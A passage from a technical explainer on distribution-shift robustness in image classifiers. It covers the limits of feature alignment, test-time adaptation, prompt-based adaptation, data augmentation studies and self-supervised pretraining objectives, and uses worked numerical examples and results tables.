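For any network, the source and target error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. A model with no errors on the source labels half of the images "cat" (r = 0.5), so it is wrong on at least 40% of the target images. Of every 100 target photographs, 90 show cats, but perfect alignment lets the model label only 50 "cat". It must therefore give at least 40 of the cats features that the model labels "dog". A model that recognised both animals well and ignored the difference between source and target could have had a low error in both domains.

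Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind. If Y is the label and Z the features, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½·(D(Y) − D(Z))²,

provided that D(Y) is at least as large as D(Z). D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the source and target distributions of a quantity, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the cats and dogs, with D(Z) = 0, the theorem gives a minimum of only about 7 points, much weaker than the 40 points from counting. Its advantage is that it also covers partial alignment. As D(Z) falls, the guaranteed minimum rises.

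Alignment can also fail when the class proportions are equal in both domains. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single number x as the input. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −½. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1½. Half the examples in each domain are positive, and the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is always right. If the feature extractor adds 1 to source values and subtracts 1 from target values, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so they are perfectly aligned. But the positive examples are now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Any answer that is right in one domain is therefore wrong in the other, and a classifier's error rates on the two domains always add up to 100%.

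In the Ben-David bound, the transformation reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1. The developer would see a low source error and perfectly matched features, with no sign that anything was wrong. This can happen under pure covariate shift, since one rule labelled both domains correctly in the original space. Aligning the features can change how they relate to labels even when the relation between images and labels stays the same.

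Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets whose class proportions differed. Target accuracy peaked within about 10 iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the decline to excessive alignment. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but ordinary overfitting to the source may also have contributed. Ganin and colleagues had also seen target accuracy decline slightly on Office, and the decline was much more pronounced when they switched the domain classifier off.

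*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn matched features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ between the source and target. One remedy is to weight the source images before matching. In the example, each source cat gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each source dog gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This makes the weighted source 90% cats, as in the target, and removes the conflict.

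The developer has to estimate the target proportions first. Suppose a model labels 90% of source cats and 10% of source dogs as "cat", and labels 82% of the target images as "cat". If these rates carry over to the target, the true share of cats, q, satisfies 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.82, which gives q = 0.9. A new camera that makes dogs harder to recognise would change the rates and make the estimate wrong. Proportions and appearance often change together in practice, and *RLSbench* (2023) tests adaptation methods under this combination, which it calls relaxed label shift.

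In *RLSbench*, popular adaptation methods often improved on a model trained only on source images when the class proportions stayed the same, but tended to be less accurate than that model when the proportions changed severely. One simple correction that helped was to sample the source images, and the target images using pseudo-labels, so that all classes appeared equally often during training. Another was to adjust the final class probabilities after training, using an estimate of the target proportions. With both corrections, existing methods such as FixMatch and a conditional version of DANN did significantly better than the source-only model. Methods designed specifically for changes in class proportions often failed to improve on it. The tests therefore support adaptation with corrected proportions much more strongly than they support alignment alone. In a separate comparison that added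 unlabelled images to several WILDS datasets, many adaptation methods also failed to outperform ordinary training.

### Adapting during use

A hospital that buys a finished model may have no access to its training images, and its own images may keep changing. Test-time adaptation updates the model on whatever it is asked to classify. The simplest form changes no trained weights. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature z as

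γ·(z − m)/s + β,

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are trained weights. During training, the network computes m and s from each batch of images. In ordinary use it relies on stored averages from training. Test-time adaptation replaces these with the mean and standard deviation of the new images.

If a new scanner changes a feature from z to a·z + b, where a > 0, the feature's mean changes from m to a·m + b and its standard deviation from s to a·s. Subtracting the new mean and dividing by the new standard deviation gives the same value as before, so the change of scanner does not affect the later layers. Real shifts are seldom this regular, but many changes in brightness, contrast and noise are partly of this form.

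Re-estimating the statistics, like alignment, can fail when the proportions of the classes change. For example, a feature might be 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. With equal numbers of each, its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so its normalised value is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With 90% cats, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the normalised value is +0.33 for cats and −3 for dogs. Cats are now much closer to the boundary at zero, where a little noise can change the answer. In a batch of only cats, the feature becomes 0 for every image and carries no information. Camera traps can produce such batches because one animal may trigger a long run of photographs.

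In *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement*, Karatsiolis and Kamilaris (2025) instead adapt the model before deployment. They use target images to re-estimate a source model's batch-normalisation statistics, and train a second network to reproduce its features on unlabelled images from both domains. The second network keeps the source model's final classifier. They report better results than earlier methods on corrupted versions of four datasets. Corrupting an image doesn't change its class, so these tests show little about how the method performs when class proportions change too.

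Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021), goes a step further and also trains γ and β. For each batch it lowers the average entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ_c p_c·log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has all the probability. Tent changes only γ and β, a small fraction of the network's weights, and leaves the filters alone. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 had an average error of about 60% without adaptation and 50% with re-estimated statistics. Tent reduced this to 44%.

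Lower entropy doesn't always mean fewer errors. Suppose there are two classes and the probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's score for "cat". The slope of the entropy with respect to u is −u·p(1 − p), so each update pushes a positive score up and a negative one down. An image at 60% for "cat" moves towards 100%, whether or not it shows a cat. This helps if most predictions are right and the changes to the shared weights also improve predictions on other images. But entropy is also zero if the model assigns every image to the same class with complete confidence, and the formula doesn't prevent this.

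Test-time training gives the model a task whose answer is known for any image. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, rotated images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the rotation as well as the class. The two tasks shared a feature extractor. When a new image arrived, they updated the extractor on the rotation task alone, then classified the image. In an online version, the updates accumulated from one image to the next. Unlike Tent, this approach requires training the original model on the extra task. It also works only if the two tasks benefit from similar changes to the features. Rotation would be a poor choice for tissue patches, which have no natural upright position.

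A deployed model may process images for months while conditions change. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tried to keep errors from accumulating. They generated pseudo-labels with a slowly changing average of the model and, at each step, reset a small random selection of weights to their original values.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (*RDumb*, 2023) tested whether such methods keep working over time. Their benchmark is a very long stream of corrupted ImageNet photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually changes into another. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually made the model less accurate than it would have been without adaptation, including some designed to prevent such a collapse. Shorter tests had missed this because the methods do help at first.

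*RDumb* introduces a baseline of the same name, which adapts by a form of entropy minimisation and resets the whole model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. It matched or outperformed the more elaborate methods on all the benchmarks in the study. Each reset discards what the model has learned about the current conditions, but the model can relearn most of it quickly. Any method for continual adaptation should therefore have to beat periodic resets in a test long enough for collapse to appear.

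### Starting from a large pretrained model

Large pretrained models may already place images of one class from different domains close together in their feature space, which makes pretraining an alternative to explicit alignment. However, updating every weight in such a large model for each new hospital or camera takes a lot of compute, so researchers have recently looked for ways to adapt these models with smaller changes.

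*A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Desale, Mishra and Sinha, 2026) applies self-training to CLIP, training a linear classifier and only the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. The model is first trained on labelled source images. It then assigns pseudo-labels to target images that it classifies with confidence above a threshold of 0.85. The threshold falls by a tenth in each cycle, to a minimum of 0.7, so harder images are added later. Despite the title, this second stage doesn't involve reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

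Both stages include images altered by adversarial attacks, because the aim is a model that withstands attacks in the new domain. Desale and colleagues report average accuracy gains over existing methods of 10.2% on unaltered images and 15.8% under attack. The second average is high mainly because of one dataset, OfficeHome, where the gain was 34.5%, compared with 7.5% on VisDA and 5.4% on PACS. Their comparison also shows that domain adaptation by itself does little for adversarial robustness. When adapted from photographs to paintings in PACS, DANN classified 89.0% of unaltered images correctly but only 5.5% of attacked ones. A method that added adversarial training to domain adaptation classified 82.1% of unaltered images and 59.0% of attacked ones correctly.

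Prompt-based adaptation keeps the pretrained model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to its input. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. Visual prompting changes the pixels, for example by adding a trained pattern to every image before the model processes it. Visual prompt tuning adds trained lists of numbers, called prompt tokens, alongside the lists that a vision transformer computes from the image patches. The shallow version adds these tokens only at the first layer, while the deep version adds separate tokens at every layer.

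ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has 12 layers, 768 numbers per token and about 86 million weights. Fifty prompt tokens in every layer add only 50 × 768 × 12 = 460,800 trained values, about half a percent of the model's weights. The memory saving during training is smaller. Xiao and colleagues point out that the gradient still has to pass back through the whole network to reach the prompts, so the computer must keep every layer's intermediate results, which typically take up most of the memory.

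A pattern in the pixels can also adapt a model that a company offers only as an online service, with no access to its weights or gradients. The developer shifts all the values θ of the prompt slightly in a random direction Δ, whose entries are +1 or −1, and then in the opposite direction. The difference in loss L gives a rough estimate of the gradient:

[L(θ + aΔ) − L(θ − aΔ)] / (2a) · Δ,

where a is the size of the shift. Each estimate takes two queries to the service and is noisy, because it only measures the slope along one direction.

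The standard training objectives for both forms of prompt use labelled images, so prompts alone don't let a model adapt without labels. Methods for unlabelled images combine prompts with the ideas already described. Test-time prompt tuning, which Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image to lower the entropy of CLIP's average prediction over altered copies of that image. Among the methods in the survey, OT-VP trains a single visual prompt for the target domain by aligning feature distributions, and PASS adjusts the style and shape of medical images at test time without retraining the model. Xiao and colleagues describe sizeable gains under domain shift from trained pixel prompts like these.

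Freezing the model limits the damage a bad update can do, but the older problems can still occur. If a prompt made the features of two domains match exactly, the 40-point minimum from the cats and dogs example would still apply, because that argument doesn't depend on how the features came to match. A prompt that lowers entropy can also produce confident mistakes. Deleting the prompt undoes all the adaptation, so a periodic reset like the one *RDumb* tested doesn't require a stored copy of the model's original weights.

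## When does data augmentation improve robustness?

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its training images. In the simplest version the altered copy keeps its original label, and training minimises

(1/n) Σ E_t[ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)],

where t is a randomly chosen change, such as a rotation, and E_t is the average over such changes.

Data augmentation improves robustness only if the label is still correct after the change and the change resembles variation the model will meet in use. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. Mirroring daytime photographs keeps their labels correct but does little to prepare a model for the night. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a dominant direction in research on robustness to corruptions. Most of the disagreement about it concerns the requirement that the changes resemble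 those met in use.

### AugMix, mixup and CutMix

Networks that train on one kind of blur or noise tend to memorise it and still fail on other kinds. Applying many operations in a row gives more variety, but the image soon becomes unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, instead averaged several lightly altered copies of the same image:

1. Pick one to three operations at random, such as rotating or shifting, and apply them to the original in sequence. This sequence is a chain.
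2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time.
3. Average the three results with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the average with the original in a random proportion.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 120, 80 and 150 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 60 + 24 + 30 = 114. If the original has a weight of 0.4 in the final blend, the pixel becomes 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 114 = 108.4. The changes partly cancel, so the image stays close to the original even if each chain distorts it noticeably.

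AugMix also changes the loss. For each training image the model processes the original and two augmented copies, and the loss is

ℓ(p, y) + λ·JS(p, p₁, p₂),

where p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the three versions and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If M is the average of the three predictions, then

JS = ⅓·[KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], with KL(p‖M) = Σ_c p_c·ln(p_c/M_c).

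If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other, M is 0.7 and JS is about 0.19. JS is zero when all three predictions agree. The loss uses the class label only for the original image, but the method still assumes that the changes preserve the class. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a colour change that can make a photographed bird look like a different species. The consistency term would then train the model to ignore the colour difference between the two species.

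Mixup and CutMix combine two training images. Mixup takes a weighted average of their pixels and uses the same weights for their labels, so a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph has the label "70% cat, 30% dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and divides the label according to area. CutMix labels are sometimes wrong, because a rectangle from a dog photograph adds "dog" to the label even if it contains only lawn.

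Hendrycks and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a version of it with the same 15 kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C. The table gives averages over four networks.

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% |
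| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

CutMix slightly improved ordinary accuracy but did not protect against corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues removed components of AugMix from one of the networks to see which produced the gain. The error on corrupted images was 26.9% with standard training, 17.0% with single random chains, 13.1% with mixed chains and 11.2% with the consistency loss added. Variety therefore accounts for most of the gain. Combining AugMix with mixup raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing didn't always help.

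The gains were smaller on ImageNet. For ImageNet-C, researchers often divide a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early network, and average the results. Training with AugMix lowered this average for a ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%, and lowered its error on unaltered photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness, so that the model would not be trained on those corruptions.

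### Stylised images and texture

Augmentation can also aim to change which features a model uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) measured how strongly standard networks rely on texture rather than shape. Networks were much worse than people at recognising silhouettes and line drawings, but this was weak evidence of a texture bias, because networks do badly on most unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one category with the texture of a different one.

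Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, with no instructions about shape or texture. Four networks classified the same images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, the highest of the four networks, and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Many of the images were hard to recognise, and these percentages exclude answers that matched neither.

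Geirhos and colleagues then redrew all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer predicted the class. To check this, they trained networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. These networks had the right class among their top five answers 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time on the stylised version. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It also performed better than an ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every distortion in the study, including noise and reduced contrast.

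Training only on stylised images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuning on ImageNet, raised it to 76.7%.

The experiment is good evidence that these networks relied on texture, but weaker evidence that relying on shape made them robust. Stylised training also exposes a network to thousands of unusual fine patterns, which could improve robustness by themselves. Blur was the only distortion that the stylised network handled worse than the ordinary one. This counts against the shape explanation, since blur removes fine texture but leaves the general outline. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail, which would mean that the patterns seen in training still mattered. Later tests on unfamiliar corruptions also cast doubt on the shape explanation.

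### Does robustness carry over to unfamiliar corruptions?

Removing the test corruptions from the training operations, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, may not be enough to make the test fair. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on overlaid copies of images and tested them on motion blur. None had trained on blur, but those trained on geometric changes did much better than the baseline. Those trained on colour changes did no better. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a photograph makes it look much like a blurred one.

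To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network as a feature space. They represented each change t by its average effect on the features,

f(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)],

where φ(x) is the network's feature vector for x. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

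where c runs over random instances of the corruption. The formula takes the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. When the researchers trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was nearly zero.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 subsets of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, meaning that networks usually made fewer mistakes when their training augmentations were more similar to the corruption. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies a lot between photographs.

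If similarity explains part of the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should be smaller on corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space. They adjusted the severity so that a network with ordinary training was about as accurate on the new set as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection method before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. Besides AugMix and stylised training, they tested Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, and DeepAugment, which passes an image through another network and distorts that network's internal representation of it. All the models in the table are ResNet-50s.

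| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix each gained about 9 points over ordinary training on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix's gain fell to 5 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1. The gain from stylised training fell from 6 points to about 2. If relying on shape protected against corruption in general, more of that gain should have carried over. Mintun and colleagues suggest that stylised training mainly helps with fine, high-frequency patterns, which are less common in the new set.

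Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain seven-point losses like Patch Gaussian's on the new corruptions. None of five models that owed their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data lost that much, and a vision transformer did better on the new set (41.1% error against 44.5%). The averages also depend heavily on which corruptions the set contains. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on one kind of noise but by only about 2 on dark sparkles. One of the ten corruptions, a scattering of pixels, looks like impulse noise even though the measure placed the two far apart, so the new set may still overstate the robustness of some methods.

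These results support the claim that augmentation protects against corruptions that resemble the changes in training, but not that it makes models robust in general. A broad mixture of augmentations covers more corruptions, and adding dissimilar operations does little harm, so a broad mixture is a sensible default when a developer can't predict the shift. But a method can do well on ImageNet-C just because its augmentations resemble the benchmark's corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. They also suggest that gains on synthetic corruptions will transfer to real photographs only if the synthetic and natural changes look alike, which could explain why Taori and colleagues found such a weak relationship between synthetic and natural robustness.

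### Varying only what shouldn't affect the answer

A developer who knows how the environments differ can choose augmentations that work better than a broad mixture. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between two kinds of feature that vary across domains. Some, such as the particular trees in front of a wildlife camera, are irrelevant to the label, while others, such as the habitat, help predict it, because elephants live in the Kenyan savanna but not in a Guatemalan forest. A targeted augmentation randomises the irrelevant features and preserves the useful ones.

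For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut animals out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, using only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species. This changes the trees but keeps the habitat roughly the same. To test whether habitat matters, they also pasted the animals onto backgrounds from any camera.

| Training on iWildCam | Macro F1, cameras in training | Macro F1, new cameras |
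|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5% | 30.2% |
| Any background | 47.1% | 34.7% |
| Background from a camera that recorded the species | 50.2% | 36.5% |

The best existing method in the comparison scored 33.3% on images from new cameras. Most of the targeted augmentation's improvement came from simply changing the background, and preserving the habitat added another 1.8 points. Models trained with the targeted augmentation also showed effective robustness, whereas general-purpose augmentations only moved models along the line fitted to ordinary models. Preserving the habitat makes sense as long as animals live in the same habitats at the new sites as at the old ones.

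For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues randomly varied the colour along the axes of the two tissue dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, leaving the shapes of the cells unchanged. Accuracy on images from the new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best existing method in their study. Mixup and CutMix reduced accuracy in some of these tests, possibly because they blend the cell shapes that reveal a tumour.

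Gao and colleagues also proved why ordinary augmentation can fall short, using a linear model with unlimited images from each of D training domains. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, and let K be the extra error, compared with the best possible linear model, of a model that ignores all of these features. If D is smaller than p, a model without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least

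K·(1 − D/p).

With 243 training domains, as in iWildCam, and 505 such features, as in the paper's simulations, the minimum is 52% of K. Taking more photographs with the same cameras can't lower it, because the model still has too few cameras to separate the useful features from those that happen to accompany them. General-purpose augmentation, such as mirroring the images, leaves this minimum unchanged. Randomising every feature that differs between domains is worse in this setting, because the extra error is then exactly K, regardless of the number of domains. Targeted augmentation leaves the model only the useful features to learn (5 of the 505 in the simulations), and once D is large enough, the bound on the extra error falls roughly in proportion to (ln D)/D. Real networks aren't linear, however, and real datasets are finite. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, general-purpose augmentation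 did help, though less than targeted augmentation.

Targeted augmentation helps less when the pretrained model is strong. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, accuracy on images from the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 96.0% without augmentation to 97.1% with the stain changes. On iWildCam, macro F1 rose from 43.5% to 45.5%. Targeted augmentation also takes work and knowledge that a developer may not have, because pasting requires an outline of every animal and someone has to decide correctly which differences between domains are irrelevant.

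### Augmentation in frequency space

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this manual design in *D-GAP*. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the structure that makes an object recognisable, while the amplitudes mainly carry appearance, such as contrast and texture. Mixing the amplitudes of two images while keeping the phases of one can therefore change the style without replacing the object.

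D-GAP mixes most strongly at the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. For each frequency it computes G, the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the amplitude, and standardises G to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A sigmoid function converts the result into a share S between 0 and 1. The new amplitude is

A_new = (1 − S)·A₁ + S·A₂,

where A₁ comes from the training image and A₂ from an image in another domain. If A₁ is 10 and A₂ is 20, a frequency with a sensitivity one standard deviation above the mean has a share of 0.73 and a new amplitude of 17.3. One standard deviation below the mean, the amplitude is 12.7. Because this mixing can blur the image, D-GAP then blends in some of both original images' pixels.

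The reasoning is that a model relies too heavily on frequencies peculiar to its training domains. But a large gradient could equally mark a frequency that is useful in every domain, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient measures only local sensitivity. They compared the tenth of frequencies to which the model was most sensitive across groups of images. In a galaxy dataset, the overlap was 0.555 for different classes from the same telescope and 0.545 for the same class from different telescopes. The difference is in the predicted direction but tiny.

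The comparisons with parts of the method removed are more informative. Camelyon17 and Galaxy10, the galaxy dataset, use accuracy, and iWildCam uses macro F1.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2% | 91.4% | 54.3% |
| Pixel mixing only | 29.1% | 69.8% | 68.2% |
| Frequency mixing only | 35.6% | 95.7% | 77.9% |
| Fixed low-frequency mixing instead of gradients | 36.0% | 96.1% | 80.5% |
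| Full D-GAP | 36.8% | 96.4% | 83.4% |

Most of the gain comes from mixing amplitudes. Choosing the frequencies by gradient adds less than a point on the first two datasets and about 3 points on Galaxy10, and it makes each training step take about 3.7 times as long as an ordinary one. The Camelyon17 result isn't directly comparable with the 90.5% from stain changes, because the network here started from self-supervised pretraining and scored 91.4% without augmentation. On iWildCam, D-GAP performs about as well as pasting animals and requires no outlines.

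For iWildCam and Camelyon17, Wang and colleagues took the second image from other training domains. For Galaxy10, they took it from the unlabelled test images, because all the training images came from one telescope. The study's largest improvement, on Galaxy10, is therefore a domain adaptation result and doesn't show that D-GAP would help with a telescope whose images the developer has never seen.

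### Training images from diffusion models

All these methods rearrange or distort existing photographs. A diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, can add content that the training set lacks, such as a waterbird on land. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, used one to help train a small network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of a large CLIP model, the teacher. Their method, ConfiG, first trains a student on the biased real images. It then searches for generated images that minimise

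s² + (1 − t)²,

where s and t are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the intended class. If the teacher gives 0.95 and the student 0.1, the value is about 0.01. If both give 0.95 it is about 0.9, and if both give 0.1 it is 0.82. The search therefore favours images that the teacher recognises and the student doesn't. The teacher's confidence serves as a check on the label, and nobody has to name the spurious feature in advance.

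In one test, the training set had 250 images per class and showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. The test set contained all four combinations of bird and background. Popp and colleagues report each model's accuracy on the combination it handled worst. They gave the competing diffusion methods roughly the same amount of computation for generating images.

| Training of the student | Worst-group accuracy, basic cropping | Worst-group accuracy, stronger cropping, flips and CutMix |
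|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 13.0% | 36.6% |
| Diff-Mix, an earlier diffusion method | 32.1% | 39.0% |
| ConfiG | 39.5% | 53.1% |

The most useful control, in the right-hand column, is ordinary augmentation of the real images. It takes far less compute than running a diffusion model, yet it raised worst-group accuracy almost to the level that ConfiG reached with basic cropping. A comparison without this control would have overstated the need for generated images. Adding the generated images to the stronger augmentation still raised accuracy by about 16 points. On a set of sports photographs whose locations changed between training and test, real images with a strong standard augmentation reached 61.7%, compared with 58.7% for ConfiG with basic cropping. Combining ConfiG with the strong augmentation reached 69.8%.

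CutMix helped here, although it had harmed some of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, possibly because the student learns from the teacher's predictions and so may depend less on labels split in proportion to area. The teacher also limits what the method can achieve. The teacher scored 93.8% on the worst combination of bird and background before any of this training, so ConfiG transfers robustness that the teacher already had. When Popp and colleagues used weaker teachers, the students became less accurate, though ConfiG still did better than training on real images alone. A developer whose images are unlike the training data of both CLIP and the diffusion model has no such source of robustness.

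## What does self-supervised pretraining add?

In the waterbird experiment, the student network got its robustness from CLIP, which had learned from captions. Self-supervised pretraining requires neither captions nor labels. A developer trains a network on unlabelled images, using a task constructed from those images, and then uses labelled images to train a classifier on the network's features. How well the classifier withstands a shift depends partly on which differences between images the features preserve. The pretraining task and the choice of unlabelled images both affect which differences the features preserve.

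### Three training tasks

Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same image, called views. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the alterations include random cropping, flips, colour distortion and blur. The network turns each view into a feature vector. For a view i and its matching view j, the loss is

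ℓ = −ln[exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ)],

where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum runs over the matching view and the views of other images in the batch. This loss is called InfoNCE. As *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) explains, it is the ordinary classification loss for picking the right match out of a set of candidates.

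Suppose a view has a similarity of 0.8 with its match, and 0.5 and 0.1 with views of two other images. With a temperature τ of 0.5, the match gets a probability of 0.56 and the loss is 0.59. With τ = 0.1, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. A low temperature also concentrates training on the closest wrong candidate. At τ = 0.1, the gradient pushes away the image with similarity 0.5 about 55 times as strongly as the one with similarity 0.1. Because the loss uses no labels, the image pushed away most strongly may well show the same kind of animal as the original view.

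Self-distillation doesn't need other images to push away. In DINO, a method from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network with the same design. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← m·θ_teacher + (1 − m)·θ_student,

with m slightly below 1. By default, according to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), DINO takes two large crops of each image, covering at least 32% of it, and eight small ones. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all ten. Each network assigns a crop to a set of categories that have no meaning in advance, and the loss is

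L = −Σ_u Σ_{v≠u} Σ_k q_k(u)·ln p_k(v),

where u is a large crop, v any other crop of the same image, and q_k and p_k are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to category k. There are 18 pairs of crops per image, and 16 of them pair a large crop with a small one. The student therefore has to predict from an ear or a paw how the teacher will categorise most of the cat.

Both networks could agree perfectly by giving every image the same output. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) describes how DINO avoids this. DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so that no single category scores highest for every image, and uses a low temperature, so that the teacher can't spread its probability evenly over all the categories.

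Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, which He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced, typically hides 75% of the patches. In an image 224 pixels wide with patches of 16 pixels, the encoder processes only 49 of the 196 patches. A small decoder then predicts the hidden pixels, and the loss is the average squared error

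L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²,

where M is the set of hidden patches, x_i is the true content of patch i and x̂_i the prediction.

### What the features ignore

Contrastive learning and DINO train a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, so its features become less sensitive to whatever the alterations change, such as position in the frame, scale, colour and sharpness. Being less sensitive to colour helps if a new camera has different colours, but could hurt if colour separates two species of bird. Masked reconstruction doesn't train the network to ignore these properties, because it needs colour, lighting and position to predict the missing pixels. Scardecchia notes that reconstruction methods tend to learn features less closely related to the meaning of an image, and usually need full fine-tuning to compete on later tasks.

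In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) compared the objectives using the same source data, encoder design and number of updates. They pretrained ViT-B/16 networks on frames from a video collection for 80,000 updates, froze them, and trained small classifiers or other heads for each task. On ImageNet, DINOv2, a successor to DINO, reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for MAE. MAE did better at estimating how a camera had rotated between video frames, with 86.2% accuracy compared with 45.2% for DINOv2. This fits the idea that matching crops removes information about position and viewpoint that reconstruction keeps.

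The study did not measure robustness to distribution shift, since each head was trained and tested on the same dataset. It also trained for a short time, which may disadvantage MAE because MAE keeps improving over very long training. Adding MAE's loss to DINOv2's raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, to 62.8%, so the two kinds of information can complement each other.

### From DINOv2 to DINOv3

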